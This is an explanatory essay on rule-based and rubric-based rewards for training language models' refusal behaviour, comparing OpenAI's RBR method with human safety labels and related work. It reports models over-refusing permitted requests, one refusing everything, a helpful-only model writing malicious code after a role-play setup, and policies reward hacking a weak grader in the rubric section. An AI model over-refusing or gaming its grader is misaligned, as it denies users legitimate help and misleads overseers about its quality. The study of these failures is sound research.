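When OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade its own training answers, the grader received an answer, a rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt, with no worked examples. OpenAI's simplest illustration of a rubric has four classes:

- a refusal in the desired style;
- a refusal in an undesired style, for example an evasive or rambling one;
- an answer that contains disallowed content;
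- a safe answer that is not a refusal.

Since the reward for a refusal depends on the prompt, the developer has to know which prompts are harmful before training starts. If the developer misjudges a prompt, the model is rewarded for the wrong behaviour even if the grader classifies the answer correctly.

OpenAI wrote several rubrics for different kinds of content and published one as an example, which is much more detailed than the four classes. The grader first considers whether the message is a refusal, whether it gives reasons, and whether it contains harmful content. It then picks from options lettered A to R. Option A is a bare refusal, meaning an apology beginning with "I" and a statement of inability, with no "we", no reasons, and no mention of safety, laws or policies. Option B is a refusal that explains which safety setting caused it. Other options separate kinds of harmful content,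 such as extremist material.

The grader has to output its letter grade before its explanation. Language models generate text in order, so the explanation can't improve the grade, but the explanation can still help a developer work out why the grader misclassified an answer.

OpenAI weighted the rule-based score to overcome the ordinary reward model's unwanted preferences. Its GPT-4 report gives no formula for those weights, but Mu and colleagues published one in 2024 for the more elaborate version of the method.

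### Constitutional AI: principles that become preference data

A few months before GPT-4's release, Anthropic published another way of training a model from written instructions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) set out 16 principles about harmlessness. Many overlapped, and most were broad. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

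Training had two stages. In the first, a helpful-only model (one with no training to refuse harmful requests) answered a harmful prompt, criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. The label could record the judging model's uncertainty as probabilities, such as 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B.

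This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a single reward model on both sets, and then trained the policy against it as in RLHF. The principles therefore affect the reward only through examples, and no grader consults them while the policy is learning.

Mu and colleagues had two objections to Constitutional AI. The first is that broad principles leave the judging model to decide what counts as harmful, whereas a company with a product needs to specify which requests its model should refuse, and in what style. The second is that some of the specification can get lost when it is converted into preference data. Their evidence is the unbalanced preference data, described earlier, that led a policy to refuse everything. But humans labelled that data, so the case shows only that this kind of loss can happen,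 not that it happened in Constitutional AI.

Broad principles, such as an instruction to respond as a wise and polite person would, apply to situations that no list of forbidden content anticipates. The 19 harms that Sparrow's rules did not cover illustrate this advantage. However, it is harder to check whether a model has followed a broad principle. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their models overly harsh or led them to add stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help, but they judged this by reading examples and did not measure it.

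Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. This was partly because the instructions had changed. The crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

### Another meaning of "rule-based reward"

In work on mathematical reasoning and programming, a "rule-based reward" usually means that an ordinary program checks the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two such checks. The accuracy reward depends on whether the answer is correct, for example whether the number in a box matches the known solution. The format reward depends on whether the output follows the required layout. The total is

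rule reward = accuracy reward + format reward,

with equal weights. No language model has to interpret a written rule.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses "rule-based RM" for checks like these and tests run on code, and "model-based RM" for a neural network that supplies the score. OpenAI's method is model-based by that definition. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, notes that other researchers call the programmed checks "verifiable rewards", a clearer term.

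Results for programmed checks don't carry over to graders. DeepSeek preferred programmed checks for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking of neural reward models in large training runs. A grader is also a neural network, so it may be open to reward hacking too. But a program that compares two numbers can't tell whether a refusal is judgmental. DeepSeek-R1's last stage of reinforcement learning added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

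### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (RBR) start with a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which gives each category one of three response types. Mu and colleagues used a simplified content policy that covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

| Response type | Example request | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
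| Hard refusal | Write a malware program | A brief apology and a statement of inability |
| Soft refusal | Describe a painless method of suicide | Acknowledges the user's distress, gently encourages them to seek help, and declines |
| Comply | Write a story in which the main character dies by suicide | A complete answer |

Each area includes some requests that resemble harmful ones but should be answered, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising its history. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy, and did not try to settle what a real one should contain.

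The next step is to break the ideal answers into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. The researchers used 21, including "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a complete and accurate response". They had observed that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy.

A proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the response type. For example, a soft refusal should encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not. The ideal soft refusal also leaves out specific resources such as web links or phone numbers. This requirement needs only one proposition, which counts against answers that give the US hotline number some annotators had favoured.

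OpenAI's shorter account, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, includes a table of simplified rules that lists complying as ideal in the column for soft refusals. The column heading appears to be a mistake, because the paper gives the same rules for requests that the model should answer.

For each proposition, the grader gets a prompt with a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and may reply only "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. This estimate is a feature, written φ_i(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. It preserves some of the grader's uncertainty, so a borderline case of judgmental language might get 0.6 and an open insult 0.99. They use a helpful-only model as the grader because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

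They also group propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. To estimate the probability of each class, they multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescale the results so that the five probabilities add up to 1. If an ideal answer had three requirements and each had a probability of 0.9, the product before rescaling would be 0.73. Counting these classes, an answer has 20 features when the request calls for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for compliance.

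### From the answers to a reward

The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score from the helpfulness reward model:

R_tot(x, y) = R_rm(x, y) + Σ w_i φ_i(x, y).

R_rm is the helpfulness score, and each weight w_i determines how much feature i raises or lowers the total. Sparrow's rules all had the same weight, but here the researchers fit the weights to examples, which requires answers whose correct order they already know.

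The researchers generate those answers with a language model. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a helpful-only model writes one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer that contains the disallowed content. The researchers check the answers with the grader, a moderation classifier and other filters, and replace any that lack the intended traits. Rules then rank the answers. In a simplified version of these rules, a refusal without judgmental language ranks above a judgmental refusal, which ranks above compliance. The perfect answers also serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

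For each pair in which one answer should rank above the other, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better)).

This is called a hinge loss. It is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1 point, and otherwise rises by one for each point the lead falls short. The loss used for preference pairs in RLHF never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it further. Once every pair has a 1-point lead, increasing the weights no longer reduces the hinge loss. OpenAI says it makes the rules only as strong as needed to enforce the safety preferences, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

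This invented example uses only three features. A user asks for something the model should refuse. The weights are currently +1.5 for "refuses", −1.2 for "judgmental" and −2.0 for "complies".

| Answer | R_rm | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | R_tot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.779 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.785 |
| Compliance | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.078 |

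For the plain refusal, the sum is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.97 − 1.2 × 0.03 − 2.0 × 0.02 = 1.779. The helpfulness model alone would have ranked compliance first and the plain refusal last. Adding the rules reverses that order, as the developer wants.

But the fitting isn't finished. The judgmental refusal scores only 0.707 above compliance, so this pair has a loss of 0.293. The plain refusal scores 0.994 above the judgmental one, for a loss of 0.006, and 1.701 above compliance, so that pair has no loss.

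To reduce the larger loss, the fitting procedure increases the weight on "refuses" and makes the weight on "complies" more negative. It would also reduce the penalty for judgmental language, because that penalty brings the judgmental refusal's total closer to that of the compliant answer. The pair with a loss of 0.006 has the opposite effect, since a larger penalty would widen the gap between the two refusals. The two effects nearly cancel out. Weights of +1.6, −1.25 and −2.3 would give every pair its margin, with totals of 1.869, 0.826 and −0.212. In a real run, the same weights have to work for thousands of prompts, so some losses usually remain.

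The example also shows that a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the rules. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much the rules can change the total, but the formula doesn't limit R_rm. With the original weights, the rules take 1.922 points off the compliant answer. If the helpfulness model had scored that answer above 3.70 instead of 2.0, its total would have been higher than the plain refusal's. Fitting the weights against the actual reward model makes this less likely on prompts similar to the examples, but it could still happen on other prompts.

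Before starting reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues test the combined reward on examples they didn't use to fit it, counting how often a flawed answer scores higher than the ideal one. On requests that called for a hard refusal, the helpfulness model alone could not separate ideal refusals from bad refusals or disallowed content, but the model and the rules together could. The test takes little compute compared with a training run, so it is a good time to discover that a feature is missing or that a simple weighted sum isn't enough.

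The weights can also be set by hand, with +1 for an ideal answer, −1 for disallowed content and intermediate values for the other classes. In tests, this generally caused more over-refusal than fitted weights did, although it sometimes made the model safer.

### Data and a capable grader

The method needs far fewer new human labels than Sparrow did. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand, marking whether each relevant proposition was true. Of these answers, 268 were to requests the model should comply with, 132 to requests that called for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that called for a soft one. Neither the roughly 6,700 safety prompts nor the four synthetic answers to each needed new human labels. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. There are so few weights to fit that about 300 prompts per category would have been enough for a low error rate.

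Besides the 518 labels, the method needs people to make the comparisons behind the helpfulness score and to write the policies and the grader's prompts. It also assumes that the developer already has a moderation classifier that can find relevant requests.

That classifier deserves as much attention as the grader. The RBR runs used automatic labels for the response type each prompt required. Human labels matched 96% of the automatic labels for soft refusals, 90% for hard refusals and 85% for compliance. If the classifier labels a harmful request "comply", the rules reward the model for helping. Mu and colleagues don't report which labels were right when the two disagreed, but a wrong automatic label would affect the score of every answer the policy tries on that prompt.

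The grader has to be a strong model. Mu and colleagues compared graders of four sizes, the largest similar in size to GPT-4. The error rates in this table are the share of comparisons in which a flawed answer scored above the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Mean accuracy on propositions | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
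| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader answered only 43.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than chance, but it produced the wrong order for hard refusals only 5.2% of the time. This is probably because the reward uses probabilities and fitted weights. A grader that almost always replies "yes" will do badly on rare traits and well on common ones, and the smallest model's scores, which ranged from 2% for insulting language to 92% for additional content, are consistent with this. But if it gives "yes" a slightly higher probability when the trait is present, the fitted weights can still make use of the difference.

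The largest grader was also less accurate on some judgements than its average suggests. It was right 99.6% of the time about threats and 96.9% about disallowed content, but only 82.9% about whether an answer fully complied with the request. A complete answer is harder to recognise than an apology because recognising one requires knowledge of what it should contain. These figures come from the same hand-labelled collection the researchers used to tune the prompts, so accuracy on new answers may be lower.

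A weak grader mainly led to over-refusal. Mu and colleagues trained a medium-sized policy with each of the four graders. Its safety stayed about the same, but it refused fewer acceptable requests when trained with larger graders. This fits the error rates, which were highest for requests that should be answered. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the intermediate ones and better again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mostly encouraged the policy to refuse, so it learned to refuse well.

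Grading also takes more computing time than with an ordinary reward model, which scores an answer in one pass. A hard refusal involves 15 propositions, each with its own prompt, so scoring one answer can take 15 queries to a large model. But the developer can see which proposition lowered the score, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a single number. In the main comparison, the model trained this way refused far fewer acceptable requests than one trained on human safety labels.

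### Changing a rule

Suppose a developer decides that hard refusals should now encourage users to seek professional help. The proposition for this already exists, but the behaviour policy counts it as a fault, so the developer changes it to a requirement. The old "ideal" answers lack this encouragement, so a model has to write new ones. The developer then ranks the answers again, refits the weights and checks the error rate. Nobody has to redo the 518 hand labels, because they only record whether an answer contains such encouragement.

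Other changes require different work, as the design of the method implies:

| Change | Work before the next training run |
|---|---|
| The grader keeps misreading a proposition | Correct its prompt, test it on the hand-labelled answers, recompute the features and refit the weights |
| A trait becomes desirable or undesirable | Rank the synthetic answers again, replace outdated ideal answers and refit |
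| The policy mentions a new trait | Write a proposition and a prompt, label examples by hand, generate answers with the trait and refit |
| The model should refuse a new kind of request | Find and classify relevant prompts, generate answers and refit |
| The helpfulness reward model changes | Rescore the synthetic answers and refit |

The researchers correct a grader's prompt over several rounds, each time running it on all the hand-labelled answers, reading the mistakes and revising the wording. Human annotation needs similar work, since somebody has to audit samples every week, find gaps in the instructions and explain the changes to annotators. But a corrected grader prompt applies to every answer at once, with no old labels to replace.

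OpenAI says that developers can update the rules quickly "without the need for extensive retraining". That is true of the reward, which needs new weights but no new human comparisons. But editing a rule doesn't change the policy's parameters, which determine its behaviour. The developer still has to rerun reinforcement learning, as well as supervised fine-tuning if the ideal answers have changed, and then repeat the safety tests before users see any difference.

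## The direct test of human safety labels against rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues compared human safety labels with rule-based rewards by training the same kind of model both ways. Their largest models were about the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI trained them on a much narrower mix of data. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, and its results come from models and refusal policies of that period.

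### Three training recipes

All three models learned from the same helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests. They differed in what the researchers added.

| Model | Added example answers | Source of the reward | Prompts in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | None | Helpfulness reward model | Helpfulness only |
| Human-label | Ideal answers that annotators chose or wrote | One reward model fitted to helpfulness and safety comparisons | Helpfulness and safety |
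| RBR | Ideal answers that a model wrote | Helpfulness reward model plus graded rules | Helpfulness and safety |

The annotators knew the policies well and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each prompt they sampled four answers from a helpful-only model, rated them from 1 to 7, and resampled when the scores were too alike. They could also instruct the model to give a particular kind of answer, such as a perfect refusal. The safety data they produced made up about 3% of the supervised fine-tuning examples.

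The human-label and RBR models therefore differ in their example answers as well as their rewards. People also decided which prompts deserved a refusal for the human-label model, while a classifier decided for the RBR model. The experiment compares two complete training methods, so a difference in the results can't be attributed to the reward alone.

Neither method noticeably reduced general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the helpful-only model scored 75.9%, the human-label model 75.6% and the RBR model 74.4%, with standard errors of just under one point.

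### What the human evaluators found

The human evaluation used prompts that a moderation classifier had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It also used 198 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. The split mentioned earlier, 283 acceptable requests to 70 harmful ones, comes from the evaluators' own judgements.

| Model | Safe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
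|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human-label | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-label model refused 15.3% of acceptable requests, compared with 3.0% for the RBR model. In one published example, a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The human-label model refused, while the other two discussed the runner's speed and skill.

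On F1, which combines the two rates, the RBR model scores 5.4 points higher than the model trained on human safety labels. But it scores only 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only model, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, and the helpful-only model also beats the one trained on human labels. That is a strange result for a safety measure, because the helpful-only model had no safety training and, in another published example, wrote malicious code for a user who had set up a role-play.

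The explanation is probably that the safety rate also counts answers to harmless requests. The published percentages yield whole numbers of answers if evaluators judged 330 per model, with 21 unsafe answers from the helpful-only model, 9 from the RBR model and none from the human-label model. At most 70 of each model's answers were to requests that deserved a refusal. If all the unsafe answers came from that group, the helpful-only model failed on at least 30% of harmful requests and the RBR model on about 13%.

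If safety is measured on those 70 requests alone, the F1 scores become roughly 82 for the helpful-only model, 92 for the human-label model and 92 for the RBR model. The RBR model is now far ahead of the helpful-only model but no longer has an advantage over the human-label model. Mu and colleagues did not publish this calculation, and it relies on counts inferred from their percentages, but it shows how much the headline comparison depends on the number of harmless prompts in the denominator.

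Seventy harmful requests is also a small sample. A model that never fails in 70 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 4%, at 95% confidence. The evaluation included no requests that called for a soft refusal, such as those from users considering suicide.

The evaluators were researchers on the team. They saw the answers in random order without the models' names, but those who had read many outputs might still have recognised which model wrote an answer. In the published samples, the RBR model's hard refusals open with "My apologies", while the human-label model's begin "Sorry" or "I am sorry". OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it had used rule-based rewards in its products since GPT-4's launch. The team released code and sample data for fitting the rules, so outsiders can check that step, but they can't repeat the comparison on OpenAI's internal models.

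### Unsafe answers on WildChat

A larger test used 790 WildChat prompts that the moderation classifier had marked unsafe, with five answers to each. The RBR propositions, OpenAI's moderation model, and Meta's Llama Guard 2 safety classifier each scored the answers automatically. The table gives the share of answers each marked unsafe.

| Judge | Helpful-only | Human-label | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
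| RBR propositions | 30.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 26.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 14.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The RBR model gave about 22 times as many unsafe answers as the human-label model when scored with the RBR propositions, and about four times as many according to the other two judges. The ratio is unstable because the human-label model's rate of unsafe answers is so close to zero, but the gap in percentage points is between 3.1 and 3.8 for all three judges.

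The propositions are an awkward choice of judge for the RBR model because they also supplied its training reward. Mu and colleagues used different prompts for the evaluation and replaced the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no thresholds, but the grader could still make the same mistakes in training and evaluation. If the policy had learned to exploit those mistakes, an independent judge should rate its answers much worse. Its unsafe rate was only 0.8 points higher under Llama Guard 2, so there is little sign of this.

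OpenAI described the safety of the two approaches as "comparable". That is reasonable when they are compared with the helpful-only model, since the rules removed about 87% of its unsafe answers by the first measure. But it is generous for a service that receives many dangerous requests, because every 1,000 of them would produce about 40 unsafe answers from the RBR model and between 2 and 12 from the human-label model.

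The human-label model refused only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 0.5% for the RBR model. Most of the human-label model's mistaken refusals in the human evaluation were therefore probably on real WildChat requests that the classifier had flagged but the evaluators considered acceptable. Developers most need a model to handle borderline requests like these correctly.

### Which error costs more

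The choice between the two models depends on how bad an unsafe answer is compared with a wrong refusal. Let k be that relative cost, and let h be the share of borderline requests that are actually harmful. The human-label model refuses 12.3 points more of the acceptable requests in the human evaluation, and the RBR model gives unsafe answers to 3.8 points more of the WildChat prompts. Human labels then do better when

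k > (12.3 / 3.8) × (1 − h) / h.

If half the borderline requests are harmful, human labels are the better choice when an unsafe answer is more than 3.2 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The threshold rises to about 13 if 20% are harmful, and to about 60 if 5% are. These figures are rough because they combine results from two tests that used different prompts. Using the 13% failure rate inferred from the human evaluation would lower the threshold to about 1 when half the requests are harmful.

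No single value of k suits every kind of content in the policy. Preventing one set of instructions for killing someone might justify thousands of wrong refusals, while preventing one mildly offensive joke might not justify two. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer the human-label model's caution on weapons and the RBR model's balance on erotic writing.

### How the human labels taught the model to refuse

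The human-label model in these tables was the second attempt. The first had refused every acceptable request because of the imbalance in the preference data described earlier. The researchers had told annotators to collect diverse answers to each prompt, but had not said how many safe prompts should include a refusal among the low-ranked answers, and only about a third did.

The training set had 2,679 prompts that called for a hard refusal and 2,679 that called for an answer. Each prompt in the first group had a highly ranked refusal, but only a third of those in the second had a poorly ranked one, so refusals appeared as good examples about three times as often as bad ones. A reward model that ignored the prompt and scored every refusal highly would have been right in about three cases out of four.

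To repair the data, Mu and colleagues wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the non-ideal answers with a refusal from the list, so that each prompt had an example of a refusal marked as a bad answer. They then refitted the reward model and trained the policy again. The new model no longer refused everything, but they had discovered the problem only after a full run of reinforcement learning.

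The RBR recipe avoids this failure. When the policy refuses a prompt correctly labelled as safe, the rules lower its reward even if no dataset contains such a refusal.

The repair also makes the human-label result harder to generalise. The 15.3% over-refusal rate describes one dataset patched with 50 stock phrases, not human labelling in general. A reward model could learn to mark down those phrases while still scoring refusals worded differently too highly, although the researchers did not test for this. Clearer instructions from the start might have made the human-label baseline stronger.

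Developers have since built the same correction into their data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an open language model from Nvidia, marks a safe, useful answer to each safe prompt as preferred and a template refusal as rejected. Its answers come from five models, which makes them more varied than a list of stock phrases.

The choice of safe prompts may matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted harmless elements that recur in harmful training prompts and wrote safe requests around them. In supervised fine-tuning, 248 of these examples limited over-refusal better than about 22,000 general-purpose ones. A model that has seen "kill" only in requests for violence needs safe examples that use the word, such as requests about killing computer processes, rather than more unrelated safe requests.

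### Fewer labels and mixed rewards

The researchers ran most of their variants on a smaller policy, trained with about 0.5% of the computing power of the largest. The appendix table with these results appears to have two column headings swapped. According to the main text, adding rules to the human-trained reward model cut over-refusal by 16 points, but the matching rise, from 75.3% to 91.7%, is in the column headed "Not-Unsafe". The figures below reverse the swap, which also makes the results for the main models consistent with those on the larger policy. "Ideal style" is the share of requests calling for a hard refusal that received one in exactly the desired form.

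| Smaller policy | Safe | Not over-refusing | Ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.9 |
| Human-label | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
| Human-label, 518 answers | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% | 81.5 |
| RBR | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Human-label plus RBR | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 93.9 |
| RBR, strong hand-set weights | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

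All these scores come from the RBR propositions, so they carry the risk of shared errors described above. The researchers averaged each result over five checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from late in training. This smooths out fluctuations within a run, but doesn't measure how much results would differ in a second run from scratch.

To test whether rules make better use of scarce human work, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 answers, as many as they had labelled by hand for the RBR grader. They call the result "slightly worse" on both safety and over-refusal, but this variant was about as safe as the RBR model and refused 22 percentage points more of the acceptable requests. It also almost never refused in the right style. They suggest that 518 answers were too few to teach the reward model which requests to refuse.

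The comparison is only approximate, as the researchers acknowledge, because different people labelled the two sets. The two recipes also used the labels differently. The RBR recipe used them to correct the prompts for a large model that could already recognise an apology, and that model then graded every answer during training. In the other recipe, the reward model had to learn the whole policy from the 518 labelled answers, which cover only about 130 prompts if each prompt kept its four answers.

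Adding the rules to the reward model trained on the full human data worked much better, cutting over-refusal from 24.7% to 8.3% while lowering safety by about 3 points. This combination was slightly safer than rules on top of the helpfulness model and had better refusal style, but it refused a little more often. The two had almost the same F1, so a developer that already has human safety labels has no obvious reason to discard them.

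The researchers also added rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2. The text reports 10 points less over-refusal, which matches the table's headings as printed. If these rows have the same swap as the others, the F1 scores still hold, but nearly all the gain was in safety.

The last row of the table tests the headline claim most directly. The researchers made the hand-set weights described earlier ten times stronger. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the human-label one, at 98.6% against 99.3%, and answered 12 percentage points more of the acceptable requests, so the rules did over-refuse less at a similar level of safety. The 4% of unsafe answers on WildChat came from one setting of the weights, and a developer that wanted fewer could have chosen a stricter setting.

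Other variants help separate the effect of the example answers from that of the reward. After supervised fine-tuning on the synthetic ideal answers, 56.2% of the model's hard refusals had the desired style. That figure fell to zero after reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness reward, although the model remained somewhat safer than the helpful-only one. A model trained with the rules but without the synthetic examples was 95.8% safe and 61.7% of its refusals had the right style, but it refused 11.2% of acceptable requests.

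Replies to prompts from users at risk of self-harm initially had poor style. The researchers improved them by adding more of these prompts, raising their ratio to safe prompts from about 1:4 to roughly 1:1, without harming the other safety measures.

### Later and neighbouring comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a replication with all three models. Two studies come close, and both used the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022.

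In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a large Google model choose the better answer in each pair, then trained one policy on its choices and another on the original human choices. Human evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI choices, 76% from the one trained on human choices, and 64% from the model before reinforcement learning. This reverses the order Mu and colleagues found for safety. But Lee and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and a policy that declined everything would have scored well. The Google model also chose between whole answers, without a detailed list of rules.

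In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used rules to label pairs of answers. For each pair, a small model picked the five most relevant rules from a pool of 100, and a larger model rated both answers against them. The researchers then trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels for the same pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the model trained on rule-based labels had the higher overall safety score, 93.7 against 91.2. On questions a model should refuse to answer, it preferred the right response 90.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the model trained on human labels. It did worse on safe prompts with alarming words, at 89.6% against 94.0%.

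Here the rules produced the more cautious reward model, while in OpenAI's experiment the human labels did. Different instructions probably explain much of this difference. OpenAI's rules explicitly penalised refusing a safe request, and its annotators worked from a detailed refusal policy. Li and colleagues' pool of 100 rules concerned only safety, and Anthropic's crowdworkers had largely used their own judgement. Li and colleagues tested reward models and did not train a policy on the human labels for comparison, so their result doesn't show how much either tendency would have affected a chatbot's answers.

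More recent experiments have mostly compared one automated method with another. OpenAI's controlled test of safe completions in 2025 used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, but it compared the new method with refusal training and did not include a model trained on human labels. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents with rubric-based rewards and compares this approach with several others, including a fixed reward formula, a safety classifier and preference pairs ranked by its own rubric.

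In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model record attributes of each prompt and answer, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and used eight fixed rules to decide which answer was better. A model trained on 465 pairs of answers labelled this way refused 85.0% of toxic prompts and 40.8% of harmless ones that resembled them, so explicit rules alone do not prevent over-refusal. They compared these rules with labels from a model acting as judge. Cost is one likely reason that human labels have dropped out of these studies. Lee and colleagues had already estimated that labelling with a model was more than ten times cheaper.

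## Where graded rules fail and how the method has changed

OpenAI wrote its 21 propositions for the narrow task of controlling when and how a model refuses. From 2025, researchers applied the same idea to open-ended tasks such as medical advice and scientific explanation, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Most of the detailed evidence on how graded rules fail comes from these systems. They mainly train models to give good answers, so their figures don't apply directly to refusals. But any model trained on a grader's scores may learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

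A rubric for a medical question might require an answer to list three symptoms, state a particular fact about blood volume, and recommend seeing a doctor. Each criterion has a weight. The grader marks it as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria.

If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, it earns 0.7. In the main experiments on medicine and science below, this score is the whole reward, with no separate helpfulness model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, contrast such rubrics with Constitutional AI, whose principles are the same for every prompt. A prompt-specific rubric gives the grader more guidance, but each of thousands of prompts needs its own, so developers often have a language model write them.

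### Credit the answer did not earn

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a cheap, fairly weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

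A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel took no part in training. It credited a criterion only when all three models agreed that the answer met it.

With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues also took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the check 25 iterations earlier and measured what share all three panel members rejected.

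| Training grader | Agreement with the panel's majority, medical / science | Newly credited criteria the panel rejected, medical | Same, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under the weak grader may come from its random errors, which make up a larger share of new credits once the policy stops improving and earns few legitimate ones. But an outside test also showed a decline. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter). The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

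Larger policies had the same problem. On medical prompts, the share of new credits that were rejected rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as it had for the policy with 7 billion.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. The other 29% were loose matches, such as an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

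Splitting a compound criterion into separate yes-or-no statements, much as OpenAI did with its propositions, may partly remedy the first type. A better grader helps more but costs more to run on every training answer.

The panel is not a perfect reference either. Medical and science experts had labelled about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject. On a 100-point measure of agreement with those labels (macro-F1), the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So the weak grader was only about five points worse than the panel on ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning makes such a gap matter more, as it does with errors in reward models trained on human judgments. The panel members also agreed with one another on 95 to 97% of criteria, so they may share errors that the comparison could not reveal.

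Running such a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a check that needs no grader. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

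### Features that please the grader

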